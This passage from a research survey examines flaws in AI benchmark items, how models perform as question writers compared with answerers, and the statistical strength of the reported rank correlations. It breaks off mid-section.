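Model-written questions do not always perform worse than human-written ones. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) tested them in 91 college classes with nearly 1,700 students and found that they performed about as well as expert-written questions from standardized exams. *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology* found no significant difference between the model's questions and teachers' questions, but neither set reliably separated stronger students from weaker ones. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large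 Language Models in Health Professions Education*, a review of the field, found mixed results. In several studies, model-written questions were worse than teachers' questions at separating stronger students from weaker ones, and many distractors did not work.

Editing may explain some of the variation. In the 91-class study, a model repeatedly criticized and revised the questions before any student saw them, whereas IEA corrected only small errors and removed repeats. But PREPARE was also designed to produce high-quality questions, so careful generation does not guarantee good discrimination, and only a trial with students can show whether questions discriminate well.

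### Writing flaws in twelve benchmarks

Balepur and colleagues checked 12 benchmarks for writing flaws, then had ten models answer up to 1,000 items from each. Average accuracy was about 75% on items with two or more flaws and 83% on the rest.

The difference also appears within individual benchmarks, so it is not simply due to some benchmarks being both harder and worse written. Accuracy was lower on the flawed items in all 11 benchmarks that allowed a comparison. HellaSwag did not allow one because every sampled item had at least two flaws. The gap was 3 percentage points in PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, 6 points in MMLU, and 18 points in Social IQa, a test of social common sense. Some of these comparisons rest on few unflawed items, since the researchers suspect that over 90% of items in seven of the benchmarks have two or more flaws.

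They then removed the flawed items and ranked the ten models again:

| Model | Rank on all items | Rank without flawed items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 4 | 3 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 6 | 5 |
| The other four | 7–10 | unchanged |

The squared differences in rank add up to 12, so the rank correlation between the two orderings is 1 − (6 × 12) / (10 × 99) = 0.927. A smaller benchmark would give a slightly different ranking even if the removed items were good, so the researchers also removed the same number of items at random, 100 times, which gave a rank correlation of 0.986. In a significance test, removing flawed items changed the ranking more than chance would. The ranking did not change when they removed items that appeared online or items that models could answer through shortcuts in the options.

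The practical effect is modest. Rankings changed only among six models whose accuracy on the full set was between 82.5% and 87.8%, and no model moved more than two places. But a different model ranked first, and people often choose between models this close in accuracy.

The random removals also help explain the gain in accuracy. The ten models averaged 76.4% on all items, 78.3% after random removal and 82.8% after the removal of flawed items (calculated from the published figures). Random removal should raise the average only if it changes the mix of benchmarks, probably by leaving fewer items from benchmarks with many flaws. That change would then account for about 2 of the 6 points gained, and the difference between flawed and unflawed items for the other 4 or so.

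### Whether the flaws cause the errors

That remaining difference does not prove that bad writing makes models fail. Moore and Diana point out that flawed and unflawed items may also differ in content and difficulty. For example, a question about a complicated legal dispute needs a long description, which is hard to word clearly, but the question might be just as difficult to answer if it were worded perfectly. Randomly removing the same number of items does not solve this problem, because it only shows how much the results vary by chance.

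The researchers used language models to identify flawed items, and these models came from some of the same families as the models that answered the questions. If an item confuses models from these families, they may be more likely both to answer it incorrectly and to label it ambiguous, even if a human expert would find it clear.

A better test would pair each flawed item with a version that fixes the flaw without changing what the item tests, and test-takers would answer one version or the other. Because both versions would have the same topic and intended difficulty, a consistent difference in accuracy would be good evidence that the flaw caused it. Moore and Diana recommend this design for students, with some questions common to both groups so that their results are comparable. They also warn against treating higher accuracy as the goal. If the correct option is much longer than the others,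 shortening it removes a clue, so the repaired item should be harder.

Flawed items are hard to repair well, however. Balepur and colleagues had three language models repair items from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, using a list of the flaws detected in each item. The share of items with two or more flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but the models introduced a new flaw into 56% to 68% of the items. All these figures are approximate because they come from automated checks.

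Earlier revisions of whole benchmarks had similar problems. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with extra distractors written by language models. Average accuracy was 79% on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro. But the share of items with an implausible distractor rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one correct answer from 10% to 22%. One item asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The correct answer is "zero", but a model added the distractor "does not change", which means the same thing. Some of the drop in accuracy must therefore come from items like this, which are harder only because they are flawed.

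### Flaws and response times

Response times can show effects of bad question writing that students' answers don't. In *The Cognitive Cost of Poor Item Design* (2026), Steven Moore analyzed 1,230 questions from US medical licensing exams, a Chinese mathematics platform for schoolchildren, and a university database course. He used SAQUET, the automated checker, to find flaws and divided them into three groups. Some flaws, such as a conspicuously long correct option, give clues to the answer. Others, such as vague wording, cause confusion. The rest change the structure of the task, for example by adding "all of the above".

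Moore expected flaws that give clues to the answer to make questions quicker and easier, and confusing flaws to make them slower and harder. Counting all flaws together would then hide both effects, because they would partly cancel out. Confusing flaws did increase the time students took, by 14% on medical questions, 29% on mathematics questions and 19% on database questions, after he controlled for the length of the question and the number and length of its options. Flaws that gave clues had no significant effect on time.

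The results for difficulty were weaker. Neither the number of flaws nor any of the three groups of flaws was significantly related to difficulty in the medical or mathematics questions. Flaws were related to difficulty in the database questions, but those difficulty ratings came from instructors, not from students' answers. Students apparently spent extra time working out what badly worded questions meant but were no less likely to answer them correctly.

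This evidence is also observational, and complicated topics may take longer to explain and to think through. Only 30 of the 653 medical questions had a confusing flaw. SAQUET is unreliable at detecting ambiguous wording, one of the most common confusing flaws in the other two sources.

It is not clear why flaws were linked to lower accuracy in models but not in these students, but the two sets of questions were quite different. About 65% of the medical questions had no flaw, whereas most items in many of the AI benchmarks had several. Flaws can also make questions harder or easier, depending on their type. Moore and Diana summarize an analysis by Robin Schmucker and Moore of 7,126 science and mathematics questions. Questions with an unusually long correct option were easier and were worse at separating stronger from weaker test-takers, while those with negative wording were harder. The detected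 flaws explained about 22% of the variation in difficulty overall but only 3% in mathematics.

### Finding bad items from the answers

Researchers can also work in the opposite direction and use the answers to find suspect items. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, begin with the common practice of summarizing a model's performance in one total score. If that total captures everything the answers reveal about a model's ability, then the chance of a correct answer follows the Rasch model, a standard formula in test theory:

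*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ − *z*))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and *z* is the item's difficulty. For an item with *z* = 0, a model with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of answering correctly, and one with θ = 2 has an 88% chance. A more able model has a better chance on every item, so success on each item should correlate positively with the total score. A negative correlation suggests a problem with the item, its key or the grading.

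Truong and colleagues used this and two related statistics to select items from nine benchmarks for expert review. In the best case, 84% of the selected items were faulty. The method can miss bad items, because an item that is too easy or tests something trivial may still have a positive correlation. It can also flag good items if a benchmark tests several unrelated skills. For example, in a benchmark mostly about history, a sound algebra question might have a negative correlation because the models that are best at history are worse at algebra.

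Bad items can greatly change model rankings when strong models have similar scores. Truong and colleagues cite GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, on which DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after researchers revised the benchmark.

Item statistics and checks of item writing can also rank benchmarks differently. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces OpenEval, a collection of over 10 million model answers to individual benchmark items. It found that a smaller share of items had low discrimination in MMLU-Pro than in MMLU, although Balepur and colleagues had found more writing flaws in MMLU-Pro. Both findings could be right, because MMLU-Pro's extra answer options make lucky guesses rarer, which improves discrimination and may outweigh the harm from some bad distractors. But different groups of models took the two benchmarks,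 which could also explain some of the difference in discrimination. Even in MMLU-Pro, some items that had passed expert review discriminated poorly.

### Faults that appear only across a set

Some faults can't be seen in any single item. In 2019, a model beat chance on COPA without seeing the premises because some small words were unevenly split between correct and wrong answers. One item asks why a woman hummed to herself. The correct answer, that she was in a good mood, contains "a", and the wrong answer, that she was nervous, does not. In the development half, "a" and "was" were associated with correct answers, and "the" and "to" with wrong ones.

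*When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* shows how much this affected scores. The researchers divided the 500 test items into 190 that the model without premises always answered correctly and 310 others. They then tested BERT, another language model, after training it on COPA's development items:

| Test-taker | The 190 items | The other 310 items |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the original items | 83.9% | 71.9% |
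| BERT, trained on the balanced items | 74.7% | 74.4% |
| An early word-association program | 65.8% | 65.2% |

The word-association program had never trained on COPA, so it could not have learned which words went with correct answers, and it performed equally well on both groups. This makes it unlikely that the 190 items were simply easier. When the researchers trained BERT on the balanced set, in which every alternative is correct once and wrong once, the gap almost disappeared. BERT's overall score fell only from 76.5% to 74.5%, so the change in how it answered was hard to see from that score alone.

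Model-written items could easily have the same kind of fault, because a model may tend to write longer or more specific sentences for the correct answer. Roemmele and Gordon do not report testing whether a model could answer their generated items without the premises.

OpenEval's data showed a similar problem in bAbI, an older set of simple reasoning tests. In one task, the test-taker reads that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and has to say what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped the items by which models answered them correctly. One group contained only items with the answer "sheep", another was almost all "wolf" items, and the third was nearly all "mouse" and "cat". The groups should not have differed by answer if the task measured only deduction, so the models' scores depended partly on which animals they tended to name.

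### Accuracy on accepted and refused COPA items

No known study compares model accuracy on the generated COPA items that the expert author accepted with accuracy on those the author rejected. Roemmele and Gordon report accuracy only for all valid items together and for each writer's valid items.

The published figures allow a rough check of whether accepted items were much harder or easier than refused ones, because the author accepted a larger share of some models' items than of others'. If they were, average accuracy on each model's items should vary with the acceptance rate. The eleven models' average accuracy, calculated from the table, ranged from 77% on MPT-7B's items to 86% on Phi-2's. These averages had a rank correlation of only 0.25 with the acceptance rates, which is well within the range of chance for eleven sets. Llama 2 7B's items were almost as easy as Phi-2's, at 85%, although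 the author accepted only 45% of them, compared with 63% of Phi-2's. This evidence is weak because the sets also differ in other ways, but it gives no sign of a strong relation between acceptance and ease.

Researchers could use the released verdicts to compare model accuracy on the 515 accepted and 393 refused items, but they would have to run the models again or obtain their original answers. Models with mid-range accuracy would be the most informative, because Llama 2 70B made only about 13 errors on all 908 items and BLOOM-7B was close to guessing. For a model such as Falcon-40B, which answered 88% of the items correctly, the difference in accuracy between accepted and refused items would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

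Separating the refused items by reason for refusal would also be important, because easy items, such as the zombie item, and harder ones, such as the broken-nose item, could cancel out in the average.

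## Evidence from comparisons: whether good answerers are good writers

In the COPA study, models' accuracy in answering items had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the rate at which the expert author accepted items they wrote. The study covered one benchmark and models that are now old. Several later studies have tested newer models as both writers and answerers, mostly in specialized subjects such as mathematics and programming. Most measured a writer by how hard its questions were or how well they separated strong models from weak ones, and none had an expert author decide which items to accept.

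### How BenchBench scores a writer

*BenchBench* starts from four existing benchmarks, in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's mental states. For each one, the researchers prepared a summary of its topics and typical terms, with a few sample questions. Six models then wrote new questions from the summaries. Their instructions set quotas for topics, question formats, five levels of difficulty and deliberately tricky questions. Some versions were in Chinese or involved images, which made nine sets in all, with 16,669 questions. (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast also wrote questions for the English computer science set.)

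Ten models, including the six writers, answered the questions. A program compared their answers with the key where it could, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded most of the open-ended ones. A question counted as broken if it failed the format checks, if it could not be scored reliably, or if a judging model found that it was ambiguous or had a wrong key. Removing the broken questions left 14,893. The researchers also calculated discrimination for the questions whose answers a program could check.

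These are the pooled results for the six main writers. The last column was calculated from the other three and does not appear in the paper:

| Writer | Broken questions | Mean discrimination | Questions with negative discrimination | Design index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 | 7.0% | 4.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 | 7.8% | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 | 9.8% | 0.1 |
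| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 | 9.5% | −0.2 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 | 8.8% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 14.1% | 0.189 | 12.3% | −4.2 |

Writers with more broken questions tended to have lower discrimination, with a correlation of about −0.62. *BenchBench* suggests that ambiguity and unreliable answer keys make questions hard without separating strong models from weak ones. That is plausible, but the discrimination figures cover only questions that passed the filters, so the harm would have to come from faults the filters missed. The correlation also depends heavily on GPT-5 mini, which was best on both measures. Among the other five writers, the correlation is only about −0.15.

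The pooled ranking does not hold in every subject. Qwen3-Next came last overall, but its questions had the highest discrimination in the Chinese computer science set (0.434, compared with 0.391 for GPT-5 mini).

### Design ability against answering strength

To compare writing with answering, *BenchBench* combines three measures into one index:

design index = *z*(discrimination) − *z*(broken share) − *z*(negative share)

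Here *z* is the number of standard deviations a model lies above or below the average writer. GPT-5 mini scores far above the others on this index, and Qwen3-Next scores far below. The other four are close together, so small changes in their results could reorder them.

The index had a rank correlation of about 0.37 with answering strength, among models that appeared in both roles. *BenchBench* does not state how many models this figure covers, but it is almost certainly the six in the table. With six models and no ties, squared rank differences adding up to 22 give

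ρ = 1 − (6 × 22) / (6 × 35) = 0.37

and no set of five, seven or eight untied models can produce a coefficient that rounds to 0.37. With only six models, the figure is very imprecise.

In the English computer science set, some models that answered questions well wrote poor ones, and vice versa. Llama models had the lowest accuracy of any family on the panel on other developers' questions (82%), but Llama 4 Maverick's questions had the second-highest discrimination of the eight writers (0.298). DeepSeek's questions had the lowest discrimination (0.173), although it answered 91% of other developers' questions correctly.

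### Why the COPA result could be different

The COPA acceptance rate reflects an author's judgment, while the *BenchBench* index reflects whether questions are sound and discriminate well. An author might accept an item so easy that it doesn't discriminate, or reject a question that discriminates well because it asks about an obscure fact.

The writing tasks also differed. The COPA prompts gave examples but no rules. *BenchBench* gave detailed instructions, including a request for plausible distractors, and required a strict output format with more than a dozen fields. Some of its broken questions may therefore come more from trouble following the instructions than from poor judgment about questions.

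Writing and answering ability were less correlated in *BenchBench* than in the COPA study. This might seem surprising, because medical questions require medical knowledge both to write and to answer, while COPA items concern everyday events. The choice of models may explain part of the difference. The COPA study's models differed widely in answering accuracy, whereas the six *BenchBench* writers were all capable recent models, and small differences between them could easily change their ranking.

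### One ability or two

*BenchBench* describes benchmark design as a "distinct meta-capability" because a designer has to know what is informative to test as well as what is correct, and has to foresee how different models will go wrong. On this view, high accuracy is not enough to identify a good item writer, so researchers should test item writing directly.

Roemmele and Gordon conclude that models that do well at answering COPA questions are also better at writing items for it. They point out that researchers have long used accuracy on commonsense questions as a proxy for the ability to write coherently, because coherent writing is harder to score.

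Both studies found a positive but imperfect relation. The disagreement is over the mismatches, which could come from a separate skill or from noisy measurement. Studies with more models, or with some control over what changes between models, are more useful for deciding between these explanations.

### Models that set each other problems

In 1535 Antonio Maria Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia to a mathematics contest in which each wrote thirty problems for the other to solve. Tartaglia solved all of Fior's, and Fior solved none of Tartaglia's. This result can't show whether the better solver was also the better writer, because a contest between two people doesn't separate the two abilities. Fior's score of zero could mean that Tartaglia wrote hard problems or that Fior was a poor solver.

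*MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write 30 mathematics problems each and attempt the other models' problems. The prompts asked for difficult problems, and each model could then revise its own problems to make them harder. A verifying model excluded 11 of the 570 problems as ill-posed. The study used the Rasch model to estimate each model's solving ability and each problem's difficulty. A model's writing rating was the average difficulty of its problems.

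GPT-5.4 was the best solver, but Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the hardest problems. The other models solved 62.9% of them on average. Xu and colleagues call the two abilities "partially decoupled". They report no coefficient, but the rank correlation between their published solver and writer ratings is 0.59. Two entries account for more than half of the difference between the two rankings. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh as a solver and last as a writer, while Gemini 3 Flash with little reasoning ranked last as a solver and eighth as a writer.

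Four of the models took part twice, with high and low reasoning effort. Their ratings allow a comparison in which the underlying model stays the same:

| Model | Solving, high effort | Solving, low effort | Writing, high effort | Writing, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2214 | 1797 | 1624 | 1208 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2268 | 1958 | 1473 | 1315 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1922 | 1568 | 1218 | 1091 |
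| Gemini 3 Flash | 1944 | 1264 | 1401 | 1226 |

Solver and writer ratings were both higher with more reasoning in all four cases. This is better evidence of a common factor than a correlation across different developers' models, which also differ in their training. But the gains were uneven, with Gemini 3 Flash gaining 680 points as a solver and only 175 as a writer.

*MathDuels* may understate the connection between solving and writing because a writer that can't solve its own problems loses less there than it would in the COPA study. If a problem is sound but the writer's answer key is wrong, the verifier supplies the right answer and the writer still gets credit, capped at the average difficulty of the problems it keyed correctly. In the COPA study, such an item would fail the validity test.

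Difficulty is also a narrow measure of quality, although the researchers did look at what made problems hard. GPT-5.2 wrote a problem requiring advanced topology, which 17 models solved, and a two-sentence problem about coloring the corners of a 12-sided figure, which only 11 solved. The topology problem needs advanced tools, but it is clear which ones to use. In the coloring problem, the solver first has to find a way to count the cases. According to Xu and colleagues, the strongest writers often hid a problem's structure in this way, while weaker ones relied on textbook templates. An expert author might well value hidden structure too, but no expert rated the problems.

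Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *League of LLMs*, report a similar separation between answering and setting questions in programming. Eight models took turns setting a question, and the other seven answered it and graded one another's answers. OpenAI's o3-mini did well on other models' questions, but its own were among the easiest. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in both roles. Guo and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are decoupled, but each model set only five programming questions, too few to rank eight models reliably as question writers.

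The scoring also gives strong solvers a slight advantage when it ranks writers. Suppose that eight models write equally hard questions, and that seven of them average 70 points while one averages 98. Only the other seven answer the strong model's questions, and they average 70. The strong model helps answer everyone else's questions, which raises the average on those to (6 × 70 + 98) / 7 = 74. Its own questions therefore look harder than the others, even though they are not. This bias would have helped o3-mini, so its easy questions are somewhat stronger evidence of a mismatch between answering and writing ability than the raw scores alone.

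At least three people checked every question and reference answer in this study and found none that was unsolvable or inconsistent. That check is close to a validity test, and it does not show which questions an expert would have chosen.

### Writing a question of a chosen difficulty

The case for linking question writing to answering is strongest when the writer has to control difficulty. A model can produce an impossibly hard question without understanding it, but to write one that a particular solver can only just answer, it has to judge what the solution requires. Pratt, Park and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ask-E* that writing such a question takes all the skills needed to answer it, and more.

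One experiment tested models as question writers, using mathematics questions and 20 solver models, which form 190 pairs. For each pair, the writer produced four trial questions, received a summary of the replies, and then wrote a final question. It succeeded if exactly one of the two solvers answered the final question correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 44.9% of sessions, Qwen3.5-27B in 37.4%, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 37.2%, Qwen3.5-4B in 27.2% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in 25.2%. The weaker writers mostly failed by writing questions that both solvers could answer.

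Pratt and colleagues take these results as a sign that success goes with general ability and that even the best models have much room to improve. The order of the models gives some support to the claim about ability, though five models are few. The room for improvement is smaller than a score of 44.9% suggests. If the two solvers have chances *p* and *q* of answering correctly, the chance that exactly one succeeds is

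*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

If one solver has a 90% chance of answering an item correctly and the other has a 20% chance, the chance that exactly one of them answers correctly is 74%. If the solvers are equally able, that chance can't exceed 50%. Many of the 190 pairs contain models of similar ability, so no writer could come near 100%.

The test also counts a question as a success when only the weaker solver gets it right. In *BenchBench*, a writer gets a lower score for questions that weak models answer better than strong models do. A writer could therefore do well on the test with questions that would lower its *BenchBench* score.

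The more unusual part of *Ask-E* is a training experiment. Pratt and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B for 200 steps, rewarding it mainly for questions that exactly one solver could answer. They gave it no new mathematics problems and no reward for answering correctly. Then they tested it as an answerer, averaging over three training runs and eight attempts at each problem:

| Mathematics test | Problems | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
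|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2022–2024 | 90 | 68.1% | 67.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 54.2% | 57.2% |
| HMMT February 2025 | 30 | 45.0% | 46.0% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 400 | 43.9% | 44.9% |

Accuracy rose slightly on three of the four tests, with the largest gain on a test of just 30 problems. The result still adds something that correlations can't, because the researchers changed how a model writes and then measured its accuracy. But the gains may not have come from writing practice alone, since the prompt also told the model to draft solutions to its candidate questions, which gave it practice at solving. The researchers compared the model with its untrained version, so practice at some other mathematical task might have helped as much.

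### Some qualities follow solving and others do not

In *From Answers to Questions*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 46 models write middle-school mathematics, physics and chemistry questions in Chinese, each with a worked solution. DeepSeek-R1 scored them from 0 to 2 on five criteria. The study did not test the models on questions they hadn't written, so it can't directly compare how well they write questions with how accurately they answer them. But the scores for worked solutions give some idea of how well each model could solve its own questions.

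In mathematics, clear and solvable questions tended to come with good solutions. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 1.97 for the quality of its questions and 1.98 for its solutions, while Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.81 and 0.42. Part of this association is unavoidable, because an unsolvable question can't have a good solution.

Results differed on the criterion of whether a question used a realistic situation. In mathematics, o3-mini scored only 0.15 on this criterion, while a 13-billion-parameter version of EduChat, a model family built for education, scored 0.42, although its solutions averaged just 0.58. Nearly all the models scored poorly on this criterion in mathematics, including those that solved their own questions almost perfectly. This suggests that the relation between writing and answering depends on which quality is rated. Models may also have left out realistic situations because they were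 not requested in the prompt.

Six experienced mathematics teachers rated a sample of 100 requests that three of the models had answered. Their ranking of the models matched DeepSeek-R1's on four of the five criteria, including the one about realistic situations. This match is only weakly reassuring, since two random orderings of three models match one time in six. Zhou and colleagues also report that the average difference between the teachers' scores and DeepSeek-R1's was small on every criterion.

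### A related task: listing every acceptable answer

An experiment from August 2026 compares models' ability to check answers with their ability to write a standard for them. Anyone who writes an open question must also decide which answers to accept, so the second task resembles part of item writing, although the models did not have to invent questions or distractors.

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". The checking task was to decide whether each word fitted the rule, and the writing task was to list all the words that did. The researchers could compute the right answer exactly, so they needed no human or model judge. They scored both tasks with F1, which penalizes both misses and false alarms.

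| Model | Writing the list | Checking words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.48 | 0.77 |

Writing improved with size but stayed well behind checking. The four models nevertheless ranked in the same order on both tasks, a rank correlation of 1. Therefore, even if every model writes worse than it checks or answers, the best answerers may still be the best writers.

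The gap applies to models that answer without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1 could reason before answering, its gap on this kind of task fell from 0.26 to 0.01. Failure to understand the rule doesn't explain the gap either, because F1 rose to about 0.99 when the researchers asked the models for a short program that applied the rule.

Software tests are more like benchmark items, because a model writing them has to choose inputs and state the correct output for each, much as an item writer supplies a question and a key. On a set of 164 programming problems, the tests that Qwen2.5 models wrote accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs, although the models were fairly good at judging whether a program was correct. The four models' rankings also agreed less here, with a rank correlation of 0.4 between judging programs and writing tests that accept correct ones.

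Chen and colleagues then replaced the wrong expected outputs in one model's tests with the outputs of a program known to be correct. The share of usable test sets rose from 21% to 69%, and the usable sets still caught about 95% of incorrect programs. The model had mostly chosen informative inputs and then worked out the wrong outputs for them, which is like writing good exam questions with wrong answer keys.

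## What a correlation between writing quality and accuracy can establish

Roemmele and Gordon conclude from a rank correlation of 0.76 that models that answer COPA well also write better items for it. They decline to explain why some models do well at both. Skill at answering might itself improve writing, or a more general ability might raise both scores. The choice of models or the way the study counted accepted items could also account for part of the correlation. The published figures can't settle which explanation is right, but they do show how strongly the 0.76 supports the conclusion.

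### Recomputing the coefficient

The 2024 paper reports the coefficient but does not show the calculation. The ranks below come from its published scores. BLOOM-176B and Falcon-7B have the same acceptance rate, so each has a rank of 8.5, the average of eighth and ninth place.

| Model | Accuracy rank | Acceptance rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
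| Phi-2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| MPT-30B | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Falcon-40B | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 | 11 | 16 |
| MPT-7B | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| BLOOM-176B | 9 | 8.5 | 0.25 |
| Falcon-7B | 10 | 8.5 | 2.25 |
| BLOOM-7B | 11 | 7 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 52.5, which gives

ρ = 1 − (6 × 52.5) / (11 × 120) = 0.76

The intervals and recalculated coefficients that follow are also new calculations from published figures, except where a source is named for them.

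### How precise it is

A different set of eleven models would have given a different coefficient. A common way to estimate the uncertainty is to convert ρ to a scale on which its errors are roughly symmetrical:

*z* = ½ ln[(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)] = 1.00

standard error = √[(1 + ρ²/2) / (*n* − 3)] = √(1.29 / 8) = 0.40

Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives 0.21 to 1.78, and converting back gives a 95% interval for ρ of about 0.21 to 0.95. The true correlation could be nearly perfect or too weak to help anyone choose a model to write items.

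The same method can be applied to later studies. *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026), for example, describes a tournament in which 18 models set each other puzzles. Each puzzle is a short program, and the solver has to find an input that makes it return "true". A model scores as a puzzle writer only if its own solution works and its opponent fails to find one.

| Study | Models | Rank correlation of writing and answering | Approximate 95% interval |
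|---|---|---|---|
| Roemmele and Gordon | 11 | 0.76 | 0.21 to 0.95 |
| *BenchBench* | 6 | 0.37 | −0.65 to 0.92 |
| Xu and colleagues | 19 | 0.59 | 0.15 to 0.84 |
| Henniger and Poesia | 18 | 0.81 | 0.50 to 0.94 |

The correlation of 0.37 in *BenchBench* is compatible with both no relation and a correlation of 0.76. If six models are ranked at random, a coefficient of 0.37 or more occurs about a quarter of the time. The approximation is rough for so few models, but *BenchBench* reports a similarly wide interval for another correlation across the same six writers. The rank correlation between the share of a writer's questions with a fatal flaw and its share of broken questions was 0.46, with an interval from −0.57 to 1.00.

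All four intervals include every value from 0.50 to 0.84. The studies measured different things, so their true correlations may well differ, but the coefficients alone are not evidence that they do.

### Models from the same family

These intervals assume that each model is an independent case. The eleven COPA models come from only six families, and models in a family usually share training data and methods. If a developer used data that helped with both tasks, all its models would benefit, and counting them separately would exaggerate the evidence.

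*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction for clustered data of this kind:

effective sample size = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

Here *m* is the average cluster size and *r* is the correlation within clusters. The COPA families average 1.83 models. If *r* were 0.5, the eleven models would count as about 7.8 independent ones, and the interval for the correlation of 0.76 would widen to about −0.02 to 0.97. This is only a rough indication of how much similarity within families could matter, because the value of *r* is a guess and the formula was developed for averages.

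Different models' errors can be strongly correlated. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), the errors of 17 models that answer questions about images had an average correlation of 0.67 within model families and 0.53 between them. By one measure, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. This result concerns which questions the models get wrong, so it does not directly apply to a ranking of models by overall score.

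A simple way to check whether a correlation depends on one model family is to remove each family in turn and recalculate. *DV-Lens* (2026), a study of how language models' parameters are organized, did this with 17 families. For COPA, the coefficient stays between 0.71 (without Mistral or without Phi-2) and 0.82 (without BLOOM), so no single family is responsible for it.

Comparisons within families are more informative because they hold constant whatever the models share. The acceptance rate rises with size from 50% to 57% in Falcon, from 47% to 57% in MPT, and from 45% to 54% to 62% across the three Llama 2 models. In BLOOM it falls from 53% to 50%, although one fewer accepted item from BLOOM-7B would have made the two rates equal. Across the four families, the author accepted 228 of 398 valid items (57%) from the largest models and 90 of 188 (48%) from the smallest. A test that pools the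 four comparisons gives a *p*-value of about .04.

In all four families the larger model also answers COPA more accurately, so the relation between answering and writing probably isn't just a difference between developers. But larger models tend to be better at most things, so general ability may explain why they do better at both.

### General ability as a common cause

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was still 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding.

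In other analyses, one general factor also accounts for much of the variation between models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation in ten benchmarks across 156 models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that one explained 90% for five benchmarks and 19 models. According to *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a 2024 study of 591 models found an average correlation of 0.73 between twelve tests.

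A correlation of 0.76 is therefore about what one would expect between any two demanding tasks. The same eleven models' scores in arithmetic or translation might well predict the COPA author's verdicts equally accurately.

General ability doesn't fully explain how models perform across tasks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites an earlier analysis in which the average correlation between tasks was only 0.56. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a coding benchmark and a test of difficult general knowledge had a correlation of just 0.04, though some of the paper's correlations are based on as few as five models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a second, much smaller component of borderline statistical significance. These results leave room for a specific link between answering and writing, but a single coefficient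 can't show whether it exists.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks grouped by what each was supposed to measure. Benchmarks for different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often ranked the models as similarly as benchmarks for the same capability did. The pattern held for models released before and after October 2024.

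They also found that benchmarks with the same scoring method tend to agree, especially when a language model does the scoring. A shared scoring method can't have produced the 0.76 correlation for COPA, because a program scored the answers and a person judged the writing.

One way to look for a specific link is to hold general ability constant with a partial rank correlation. If *x* is answering, *y* is writing and *g* is a measure of general ability, then

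ρ(*xy*, given *g*) = (ρ*xy* − ρ*xg* ρ*yg*) / √[(1 − ρ*xg*²)(1 − ρ*yg*²)]

Roemmele and Gordon report no outside test of their models' general ability, but Henniger and Poesia list scores on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, for 13 of their 18 models. Among those 13, solving puzzles and writing them have a rank correlation of 0.88. Writing has a correlation of 0.90 with ARC-AGI, and solving has one of 0.80. So a test from outside the tournament predicts writing as well as solving the tournament's own puzzles does. Holding ARC-AGI constant gives

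(0.885 − 0.802 × 0.896) / √[(1 − 0.802²)(1 − 0.896²)] = 0.63

More than half of the correlation remains after controlling for ARC-AGI scores, but with only 13 models, the interval around the remaining 0.63 runs from about 0.02 to 0.90. ARC-AGI is an imperfect measure of general ability, so some of the remaining correlation may reflect general ability that the test missed. And because a puzzle counts only if its writer can solve it, the tournament's measure of writing partly measures answering as well.

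### Filtered items and the choice of models

Replacing the acceptance rate with the yield raises the rank correlation with accuracy from 0.76 to 0.93.

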